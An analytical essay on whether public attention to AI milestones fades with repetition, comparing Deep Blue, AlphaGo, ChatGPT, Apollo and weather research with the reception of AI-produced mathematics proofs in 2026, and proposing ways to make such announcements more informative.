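IBM did a great deal to attract this attention. In *Deep Blue*, a 1997 newspaper column, Brand reported that IBM paid more than 50 websites to advertise the match. He also reported that IBM's own site received 4 million visits and had more than 420,000 individual users. If these users were separate people, they visited an average of nine or ten times each, and the online audience was in the hundreds of thousands, not the millions that Hoekenga mentions.

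The same opponents met again 15 months after the 1996 match, but the web traffic figures don't provide a good test of habituation. *In a Deep Blue mood* (Hartston, 1997) reports that during the 1996 match IBM's site at one point registered more than a million hits an hour and the server collapsed. These hits can't be compared with Brand's visits, because a hit is a request for a single file and opening one page can produce many. The site also turned people away in both years, and the number of people with internet access was growing quickly.

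Newspaper coverage gives a rougher comparison. Deep Blue's first win, in the opening game of the 1996 match, was front-page news in major American newspapers (EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess*), and the 1997 match was front-page news again. So the public had not tired of the story after one match. The second match also had more at stake, because no computer had yet won a whole match against a world champion.

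All these figures describe the peak. To calculate a half-life, researchers would need daily counts for the weeks after Kasparov resigned the last game.

The evidence for a shifting standard is better, because Kasparov stated his views at different times. In 1989, he argued that a computer able to beat the world champion would also be able to write the best plays and know everything about history and literature, which he thought impossible. IBM's *Deep Blue* quotes him as saying that he had seen "something similar to an artificial intellect" for the first time in history. History of Information's *Kasparov Loses to Deep Blue* quotes him as writing in 2010 that Deep Blue was "only intelligent the way your programmable alarm clock is intelligent".

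Kasparov had good reason to change his mind. Deep Blue won by examining up to 200 million positions a second, and it could not write plays or do anything else on his list. The match showed that his 1989 argument was wrong to link chess to general intelligence. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander explained the public's reaction similarly. He said that far more people had used computers by the mid-1990s, and they saw the win as a triumph for programmers that did not rival the intelligence people need in everyday life.

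Other people immediately denied that Deep Blue was intelligent. *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* answers commentators who said that the machine only searched "blindly" through moves by arguing that any explanation of intelligence must eventually reach small steps that are not intelligent, including the operations of neurons in a brain. Even IBM claimed on its web pages that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence. Korf (1997), in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, called the claim inaccurate, typical of a wider habit and harmful to the field. Showing that these reactions were a shift would require knowing what the same people had said before the match.

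Beating a world chess champion soon became ordinary for computers. Alterio (2007), in *Deep Blue victory still a milestone 10 years later*, put IBM's cost for the 1997 victory at about $5 million. In 2006, the program Deep Fritz beat world champion Vladimir Kramnik, and a year later its home version cost $137.50. Comparing the number of articles about the two matches would be a fair first step in measuring habituation, although the second match lacked both the novelty of a first defeat and IBM's advertising.

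People can forget a famous milestone or never hear of it. Hungarian Conservative's *AI Fatigue* describes a survey from about 2018, two decades after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Around a third of the Hungarian respondents thought it impossible that an AI would beat a human at a complex strategy game like chess within their lifetimes.

### AlphaGo, 2016

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go by four games to one. DeepMind says more than 200 million people watched. Like the figures for Deep Blue, this is a company's count of interest at its peak, and it doesn't show how quickly interest fell.

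IBM and DeepMind told different stories about the Deep Blue and AlphaGo matches, so differences in the public's response may not reflect a change in how people respond to machines that win at games. Bory (2019), in *Deep new*, compared newspapers, magazines, books, live broadcasts and documentaries about both matches. IBM and the media presented Deep Blue as an obscure, humanlike opponent in a struggle with humankind, while DeepMind and the media presented AlphaGo as a transparent, unhumanlike machine with which people could cooperate productively. Bory argues that AI companies use games and spectacle to promote the newness of their products.

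This kind of presentation may delay habituation, which depends on people seeing events as more of the same. Go also had a different audience from chess. Many people in East Asia who followed AlphaGo closely may have paid little attention to Deep Blue's match in New York.

In its next big match, in May 2017, AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie by three games to none. The Chinese authorities barred live coverage in China, where the match would have drawn its largest audience, so a smaller audience than in 2016 would be weak evidence that people had lost interest.

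### ChatGPT from late 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anyone with an internet connection could try it, whereas the public could only watch Deep Blue and AlphaGo. As a result, attention to ChatGPT lasts longer and is harder to interpret.

*How popular is ChatGPT?* (Stewart, 2023) used Google Trends, which reports the relative popularity of searches but not their number. In ChatGPT's first three months, Americans searched for it more often than for Taylor Swift. They searched for the word game Wordle about three times as often as for ChatGPT, even though Wordle had lost two-thirds of its search volume since the spring of 2022. Their searches for OpenAI rose about 15-fold, to roughly the level of searches for Samsung.

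Worldwide searches for AI as a whole had roughly tripled in less than a year. The rise began before ChatGPT, when OpenAI announced a test version of its image generator DALL-E 2. Stewart thought later interest would depend on whether equally interesting AI news kept coming.

Searches are an ambiguous measure of attention to a product, because many people type its name into Google just to open it. Somebody who uses ChatGPT every day may search for it more often than in 2022 yet find it much less remarkable. User numbers have the same problem, since they show that people kept using the product but not how remarkable they found it. ChatGPT had 100 million users by February 2023, according to *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026), and more than 500 million a week by 2025, according to Hungarian Conservative. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* gives 1.2 billion weekly users for the company as a whole.

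News coverage is a more direct measure of what people find worth discussing. Zach Perkel of the AI firm Fractal counted AI stories among the ten leading posts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, from January 2019 to 15 August 2025. Gizmodo's *The Moment the AI Hype Cycle Really Kicked In* reports the results:

| Period | AI stories in the top ten |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2019 | 39 |
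| Fourth quarter of 2022 | 89 |
| First quarter of 2023 | 174 |
| Third quarter of 2025, first half only | 337 |

The number of AI stories in the top ten nearly doubled in the quarter after ChatGPT's release, and two and a half years later it was much higher still. Attention to a single event would have faded long before then. New events kept the total high, and interest in each one could fade while interest in the subject grew. Each additional AI story in the top ten also displaced a story about something else.

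The tone became more negative as the number of stories rose. Perkel classed 27% of the AI posts as negative in the first quarter of 2025, 36% in the second and 42% in the third. People who argue about a subject are still paying attention to it, so growing criticism is not necessarily a sign of fatigue. Hacker News readers follow technology far more closely than most people, so the counts may not reflect the general public.

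Bareis, by contrast, thinks that the hype about chatbots in particular is probably past its peak. This is compatible with Perkel's record counts, because newer AI topics may have replaced chatbots in the headlines. Bareis studied company websites, statements by prominent technology figures and New York Times articles from November 2022 to August 2024. He argues that companies and the media created the excitement together by presenting chatbots as sources of knowledge, dwelling on their uncanny behaviour, staging a battle between technology giants and predicting either salvation or apocalypse.

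Surveys can measure awareness and interest without relying on click data. In 2025, Hungary's Youth Research Institute surveyed 1,000 people in the United States and 1,000 in Hungary, all aged 15 to 39. Among the American respondents, 76% said that people talked about AI much more than five years earlier, but only 37% wanted more public discussion of it. Among the Hungarians, the figures were 88% and 21%.

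Hungarian Conservative takes the low figures as a sign of fatigue and cites political scientist Anthony Downs's "issue-attention cycle", in which the public suddenly becomes alarmed about a problem, then loses interest when solving it proves costly or inconvenient. But people who think AI already gets enough discussion aren't necessarily tired of it, and one survey cannot show a decline. Researchers would have to repeat the question in later years.

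The article also cites an experiment by Çiçek, Gursoy and Lu, in which mentioning "artificial intelligence" in a product description made people less willing to buy the product. They attribute the effect to lower emotional trust, which is different from boredom.

None of these counts, surveys and histories directly measures habituation to AI achievements. To measure it, researchers would have to record how the same public responds to a series of comparable achievements, and control for advertising, importance and competing news.

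### The Apollo flights and unusual weather

The flights to the Moon are the usual example of the public growing used to a technical triumph. Hundreds of millions of people watched the first landing on television in July 1969. In April 1970, none of the three big American networks showed the live broadcast that the Apollo 13 crew made on the way to the Moon. Minutes after it ended, an oxygen tank exploded, and the flight became front-page news around the world.

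The networks' choice shows what editors expected viewers to want, but nobody can tell how many people would have watched. Viewing figures for the second landing, in November 1969, would also be a poor test of public interest, because an astronaut accidentally pointed the television camera at the Sun and ruined it, ending the pictures early in the mission's first moonwalk.

Apollo is a useful comparison for a run of similar AI results, such as one solved conjecture after another. People seem to have grown used to successful flights without losing interest in spaceflight, since they paid attention again as soon as a crew was in danger. Apollo is a poor comparison for ChatGPT, because people could use ChatGPT themselves but could only watch the Moon flights.

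Researchers have measured habituation to the weather much more carefully. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, analysed 2.18 billion tweets sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted the tweets about the weather in each county each week, then compared these counts with how far the temperature differed from the county's 1981–1990 average and with the county's temperature differences over the previous 15 years.

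People tweeted more about unusual temperatures, but the effect wore off. After a county had been unusually cold at the same time of year for more than five years in a row, people there no longer tweeted more about the cold. They seemed to judge what was normal by the weather of two to eight years earlier. The response to humid heat faded even faster, though the estimates for it are less precise.

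Moore and colleagues then checked whether people had stopped commenting because the weather no longer bothered them. They measured the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather and found that extreme temperatures still made it worse after five to ten years of exposure, so people had not adapted to the conditions they no longer found remarkable.

The five-year figure for weather does not apply to AI. Everyone in a county feels the weather every week, and a thermometer shows how unusual it is, but most people learn about AI proofs from the news at irregular intervals and have no scale for comparing one with the next. The method of checking posts against a separate measure applies better than the figure does. If people post less about each new AI result, researchers still need to measure the effects on work or science separately to find out whether the results matter less.

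Records may be an exception to the pattern. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* uses a survey of 1,605 people about the weather of 2022. People who had experienced more record-breaking hot days were more likely to say that daytime heat had been worse than in earlier years. An AI system that does something for the first time may likewise stand out even to people who are used to AI news. But the effect of the heat records was small. Ten more record days moved the average answer by less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale and had no detectable effect on belief in climate change.

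## Public attention to the mathematics results of 2026

AI systems settled enough open problems between May and December 2026 for researchers to test, in principle, whether the public was growing used to such news. But nobody appears to have published daily counts of articles, Wikipedia views or searches for all the main results, so researchers cannot yet compare how high attention to each one peaked or how quickly it faded. Weaker evidence from news reports, opinion polls and prediction markets gives little support to the idea that people had tired of AI proofs by the time Levent Alpöge released his.

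### What researchers could count

The table gives the number of days between each announcement and 5 December, which limits how much data anyone could have collected.

| Result | Announced | Days by 5 December | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | 20 May | 199 | Few people outside mathematics knew the problem |
| Navier–Stokes | 8 September | 88 | Many stories were about the dispute over credit |
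| OpenAI's October release | 6 October | 60 | 372 problems at once, with no single name to search for |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | 15 | The most famous problem of all |
| Invariant subspace problem | 2 December | 3 | Too recent, and known mainly to specialists |

The study of Wikipedia articles about plane crashes used 50 days of page views after each peak, and only the first three results have that much data. Fifteen days are enough to estimate how quickly interest in the Riemann proof first fell, but not the level at which it settled. If interest in the invariant subspace problem halves every three days, it had halved once by Saturday, 5 December, but an ordinary weekend dip could look much the same.

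Wikipedia page views are probably the best available measure of public attention, because the daily counts are open to anyone. In *English-speaking Wikipedia users' interest in astronomy*, Pössel (2026) found clear peaks in views of related articles after major astronomy news. He also compared holiday months with the rest of the year and tentatively concluded that school assignments do not explain most of the views. The method should work for mathematics too, though a larger share of the readers may be students.

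Researchers who compare page views from May and November have to allow for changes in how people look things up. Pew Research Center reports that human views of Wikipedia fell by about 8% between 2024 and 2025, which the Wikimedia Foundation attributes to generative AI and AI search summaries. If that trend continued, a later proof could draw fewer views just because more people asked a chatbot about it. Researchers also have to exclude views by bots, which exceeded 88 billion in 2025.

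Yearly rankings are too coarse to measure public attention to the mathematics results of 2026. According to bigmir)net's *Вікіпедія назвала найпопулярніші статті 2026 року* (2026), an article on celebrity deaths was the most read on English Wikipedia in 2026, and the football World Cup was in the top five. Wikipedia published the ranking on 1 December, when the Riemann proof had had at most 11 days to attract readers.

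Differences in fame are harder to correct for. Suppose, for illustration, that the article on the Riemann hypothesis normally gets 5,000 views a day and the one on the invariant subspace problem gets 100. If both rise a hundredfold, they peak at 500,000 and 10,000. Anyone who compared only the peaks would see a 98% fall within two weeks and might attribute it to habituation, although both audiences grew by the same factor. Dividing each peak by the article's normal daily views helps, but it can exaggerate interest in obscure subjects, because a few thousand readers can multiply a tiny audience.

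The few published view counts from social media are not always higher for better-known problems. Alpöge's July post about the Jacobian conjecture passed 20 million views in two days, even though he published it while, as Roytburg put it, the rest of the world was watching the World Cup final. Andrew Curran's unfounded prediction about the better-known Navier–Stokes problem drew 3.4 million views over a weekend. The platform's algorithm and the size of each author's following may affect view counts as much as the mathematics does.

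### The reception of the Riemann proof

The Riemann proof received wide coverage, which suggests that months of similar news had not worn the public out. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) appeared in 13 languages on 23 November, according to the links on its page. On Thanksgiving, six days after the announcement, the American radio network NPR covered the proof on its evening news programme in Brumfiel's report *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution* (2026). The Guardian published an editorial on it the next day. On BBC Radio 4, Yates compared the proof to Move 37, the move in AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol that human experts found hardest to explain.

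The story was still in the news on 4 December, when *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) reported that the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award the prize. By then, journalists had largely moved from the event to its consequences. The Guardian's editorial on who would control such powerful machines called the proof a test of democracy (linked in RealClearPolitics, *AI & Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

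These reports show that coverage was broad and lasted at least two weeks. Showing that it was larger than the coverage of Navier–Stokes in September would require counting articles in the same outlets on both occasions.

General readers may also have seen far fewer AI proofs than mathematicians had. In the Associated Press article *Man claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, Golden (2026) counted the Riemann hypothesis as only the second famous problem that people in the AI industry had recently claimed to solve. Someone who followed mathematics closely would also have counted the unit distance conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture and the local smoothing conjecture. People can grow used only to news that reaches them, and many may have heard of just two such claims.

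Mathematicians are a better group to check for habituation because they saw nearly every result. Quanta Magazine described their mood at the start of 2026 as shock that had turned into "something more like wonder". In September, the mathematician Baker wrote in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* that each time he had prepared a post about AI, something bigger happened first. One planned post gave way to news that Fermat's Last Theorem had been formalized in Lean, and the next to Navier–Stokes. He still reacted strongly, describing himself as angry and in mourning, but also excited about the new tools.

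The weariest response to the Riemann proof was *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (2026), a pseudonymous essay on the American site Defector. It opens by announcing that mathematics had died "last week. Or was it the week before?" The line imitates the opening of Albert Camus's novel *The Stranger*, whose narrator is unsure which day his mother died. The essay then argues that solving conjectures on an industrial scale could destroy the process by which mathematicians create new ones. The writer had lost track of the date, or pretended to, while becoming more worried about the consequences.

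Some coverage did become routine. Quanta Magazine now runs a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, and on 3 December its *Transformation* included an item on the rival proofs that VP ≠ VNP, ten days after their release. A regular column can mean that editors no longer find each result worth a long article, or that they think readers are still interested enough to want this news every week.

### A stronger result in the shadow of a more famous one

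Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released their stronger Navier–Stokes result on the same day as the Riemann proof. Williams wrote that the Navier–Stokes result would have been "huge news" on another day.

*6周AI协作撞上12年深耕，数学界迎来"黎曼猜想"证明双方案* (胡, 2026), in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, does not mention the Navier–Stokes result until the eighth of its nine paragraphs, after a long account of the two attempts on the Riemann hypothesis. A few outlets treated the results more equally, including the Hindustan Times in *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* (2026). Tao reversed the usual order by starting his list of the day's results with those mathematicians understood best, so a readable proof about the Euler equations came first and the Riemann hypothesis last.

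Tracking only news about Navier–Stokes might show a large peak in September and a much smaller one in November. Competition from news of the Riemann proof is a simpler explanation for the drop than a loss of public interest, but the two explanations cannot be fully separated. Many people would have heard in September that AI had solved Navier–Stokes and might have ignored a second announcement even on a quiet day.

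### The August correction

In August, some people believed that AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic had asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it and stated plainly that the attempt failed. But Claude had made progress on a related question, raising the proportion of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros proven to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

That is not two-thirds of a proof. Two days later, Scientific American published a correction by Howlett, *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math*, which explained that even a figure of 100% would leave the hypothesis open, because exceptions can exist even if their proportion is zero. Square numbers, for example, make up 10% of the whole numbers up to 100 but only 0.1% of those up to a million, and the proportion keeps falling towards zero, although there are infinitely many squares.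 Exceptions to the Riemann hypothesis could be just as rare and still make it false.

Anthropic's post is hard to blame for the confusion. Oxford number theorist James Maynard praised it as "remarkably restrained". People can misreport even a carefully announced result when it sounds like a more famous one.

Howlett wrote that the problem was no closer to being solved than a week earlier, and Maynard saw no way to extend Claude's approach to the full hypothesis. Exactly 100 days after the correction, Alpöge released a proof that used a different approach. The correction was accurate about the August result, but it would have badly misled anyone who took it as a forecast, because it described only one method. A forecaster also needed to consider how quickly AI systems were finding new methods.

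False reports can also make people slower to accept true ones. On 22 November, a day after the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed the Riemann proof, the Associated Press and the Hindustan Times were still calling it a claim. Ordinary journalistic caution accounts for this well enough, since nobody could yet explain the proof. False claims also persisted. Forshaw's article of 4 December repeated that the proof would fill 250,000 pages, eleven days after Alpöge had called that number a joke.

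### Polls, expectations and markets

Most of the available polls were taken before September, so they are a baseline but cannot show the effect of the Navier–Stokes or Riemann proofs. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 9% were more excited than concerned. A year earlier, the figures were 50% and 10%. The margin of error in 2026 was 1.8 percentage points, so these changes may be sampling error.

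Americans were divided on how well AI can think. In July, YouGov found that 33% thought AI was better at it than the average person, 29% thought it was worse and 25% saw no difference. They were almost evenly split on whether it thinks better than the average college professor. On 21 November, the day after the Riemann announcement, YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) asked a more relevant question, about problems that defeat the best human mathematicians. If YouGov repeats it, the answers could show whether expectations keep rising after the headlines stop. The Annenberg Public Policy Center has already asked twice how much people have heard about AI, in February–March and June–July, so a third round would allow a comparison of awareness before and after the big results.

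Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (2026) compares August surveys of the company's staff and the US public. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, but 91% of the employees who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

This 52-point gap does not show that the public is wrong. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, and employees may own shares in it. But employees may also have seen unreleased models, which would give them better evidence than the public has. The surveys suggest that telling people about another AI ability may not change what they expect, since the two groups already agreed about most present abilities. Both surveys preceded the Navier–Stokes announcement, so repeating them would be a good way to find out whether the proofs narrowed the gap.

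After the Riemann proof, the odds of a solution to P versus NP jumped on prediction markets. Raw Story's *'God help us'* (2026) described a panic on social media that such a solution could break the encryption that protects banks. A solution could do this only if it showed that P equals NP and also gave a fast enough method for solving NP problems. Most computer scientists expect that P does not equal NP, and a proof of that would not break encryption. Still, the panic suggests that the people who worried had not grown numb to AI proofs.

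The stock market is a poor measure of the response to the proof. Mowshowitz gave the heading "The Market Does Not Care" to a section of his article on it, but Anthropic's shares had traded for only a day when Alpöge announced the proof, so there was no normal price against which to measure a reaction. Golden reports that Alpöge made the discovery late on the Sunday before and asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about his "ability to announce" it. The company sold its shares on the Thursday, and Alpöge published on the Friday. This timing is more consistent with Anthropic avoiding big news during the share sale than with it using the theorem to raise the offering price.

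### Whether worn-out headlines are a danger

Someone worried about AI might see a danger in so many announcements. On this view, solving a famous problem with AI can alert the public to what is coming, but each further announcement weakens the warning, and people who have stopped reacting will ignore the more serious signs that come later.

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2017) gives the best-known reason to doubt that any event could serve as a warning. It begins with a psychological experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. When three students sat together, only three of eight groups reported it, and a student who sat with two actors pretending not to care reported it 10% of the time. Students in groups saw the others staying calm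 and stayed calm too.

Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm works because it lets people leave without fear of looking foolish, even though smoke under a door may be better evidence of a fire. He thought advanced AI would never have an equivalent, because after any achievement short of the dangerous system itself, respected experts would still disagree about whether to worry. If he is right, there is no such alarm for repeated headlines to wear out.

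This claim is compatible with his description of the Riemann hypothesis as a "coal mine canary", though the two seem to conflict. A canary's collapse was evidence of gas, and miners knew what to do when it happened, but nobody had agreed on what to do if AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. Such a proof could therefore change many people's beliefs without giving them a signal to act together.

Yudkowsky's claim is probably too strong if it means that no achievement can prompt a collective response. Within days of the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists published a joint declaration, and thousands of people signed it. But they were defending mathematics, and people may agree much more easily on a threat to their own profession than on a threat to everyone.

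Research on tweets about unusual weather gives some support to the idea that repetition weakens the warning. But extreme temperatures still lowered people's mood after they had stopped mentioning them. People who stop talking about AI may likewise still be concerned, and repeated results could increase their concern. Baker's anger and grief lasted through several announcements. *My Mental Model of AI Broke on September 8*, an anonymous post on Rough Ideas, describes how its writer dismissed AI as a "stochastic parrot" and an advanced search engine until the Navier–Stokes proof, despite having followed its progress in mathematics competitions. Two blog posts cannot establish how common either reaction is, but they show that some people still react strongly after a long series of results.

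Polls also suggest lasting concern, though it may have little to do with mathematics. According to Quinnipiac University (2026), the share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% in April 2025 to 64% in March 2026. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% the year before. People may be reacting less to each new theorem while also losing trust in AI companies.

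The warning could more plausibly weaken because each time AI solves a famous problem, people hear that something momentous has happened, and then nothing changes for most of them. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47% said AI affected their daily lives only a little or not at all, about the same proportion as a year earlier. People could reasonably conclude that news about AI breakthroughs is true but does not affect them. That conclusion would be dangerous if a later breakthrough did.

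Fading public attention would do less damage if the later signs looked different from the earlier ones. The explosion on Apollo 13 regained the attention of people used to successful Moon flights, and a cyberattack or a serious accident involving AI might do the same. The concern is stronger for signs that ordinary readers could mistake for routine progress. For example, if an AI system made an important discovery about how to improve AI, most people might see it as one more technical result.

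Other news can also draw attention away from a warning, even without habituation. Baker notes that on the day OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof, an AI safety specialist left Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. The specialist put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade above 10%. This warning was much more direct than a theorem about fluids, but it had to compete with the theorem for attention. Other AI news also overshadowed the stronger Navier–Stokes result in November, so this kind of displacement is currently better documented than habituation.

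Governments and safety researchers can act on a warning that most people do not notice, for example by testing AI systems. But they need money and legal powers, which are easier to obtain when voters care. A tired public would therefore make a response slower and weaker, even if the people responsible for watching AI missed nothing.

### Making announcements more informative

An announcement is more useful if people have said beforehand what the result would mean. In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky describes asking a panel of experts at a conference to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. The panel was silent at first. Answers to such a question are valuable because they make a person's expectations testable and prevent anyone from quietly playing down an achievement after it happens.

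A forecast for this purpose has to include more than the name of a problem. "AI proves the Riemann hypothesis" could describe a model that works alone for an afternoon or an expert who guides one for weeks. Before a run, a developer could write down how much computing and human help it will allow, what it would conclude from success or failure, and whether success would lead to any new safety measures. Deciding on safety measures in advance would also supply some of the agreed reason to act that Yudkowsky thought was missing. But no one can force a company to keep a promise it made to itself, and a competitor may reach the threshold first.

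Companies could also report their failures as clearly as their successes. Anthropic's August post, for example, begins with a failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. Howlett adds that Claude tried 650 ideas that did not work and delegated the checking to 60 other copies of itself, while the staff offered little more than encouragement. Such details let readers judge how much work went into a success.

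A report of a failure needs to include the date, model and budget, or readers may take the failure for a permanent limit. The statement "Claude could not prove the Riemann hypothesis" was true in August, but a reader who remembered only that would have been less prepared for November than one who had read nothing. A company that publishes a failure could reduce this problem by trying again with each new model under the same conditions and publishing every attempt.

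Climate researchers have tested a different remedy, showing people thresholds instead of gradual trends. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 799 people. Some participants saw continuous data, such as a place's average temperature each year, and others saw yes-or-no data, such as whether a lake froze each winter. The trends were equivalent, but people who saw the yes-or-no data judged the impact of climate change to be larger.

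Ratings in the yes-or-no group were higher by an average of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from that group would give a higher rating than one from the other group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the display made no difference. Computer models and follow-up experiments with 398 people suggested that this happens because a lake that freezes in most winters and then rarely does gives the impression of a sudden change, even when the temperature has risen steadily.

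A famous problem may make people notice a change in AI but mislead them about when it happened. *My Mental Model of AI Broke on September 8* describes the shock of seeing that AI might have produced knowledge no human had before. AI systems had already done that when they settled the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures, but its author noticed the change only with Navier–Stokes.

Whoever chooses the threshold can decide when the sudden change appears. The best scores on the Remote Labor Index, the test of freelance work, were 2.5% in October 2025, 15.8% in July 2026 and 41.3% in November. A display that shows only whether AI can do at least 10% of the projects would change from no to yes with the July score. With a threshold of 25%, it would change with the November score. A company could try to impress investors by picking a threshold its newest model had just passed, or try to avoid regulation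 by picking one far out of reach.

A solved problem also differs from the lake because it goes from unsolved to solved only once. The lake display works because people see many frozen winters followed by many without ice. A closer equivalent for AI would be to ask the same yes-or-no question about every new model, such as whether it can solve at least one open problem from a fresh, independently chosen list within a fixed budget and without human help. An outside group would have to set the threshold before any model took the test and publish the underlying scores next to the answers, so that readers could see whether a sudden change in the answers was also sudden in the scores.
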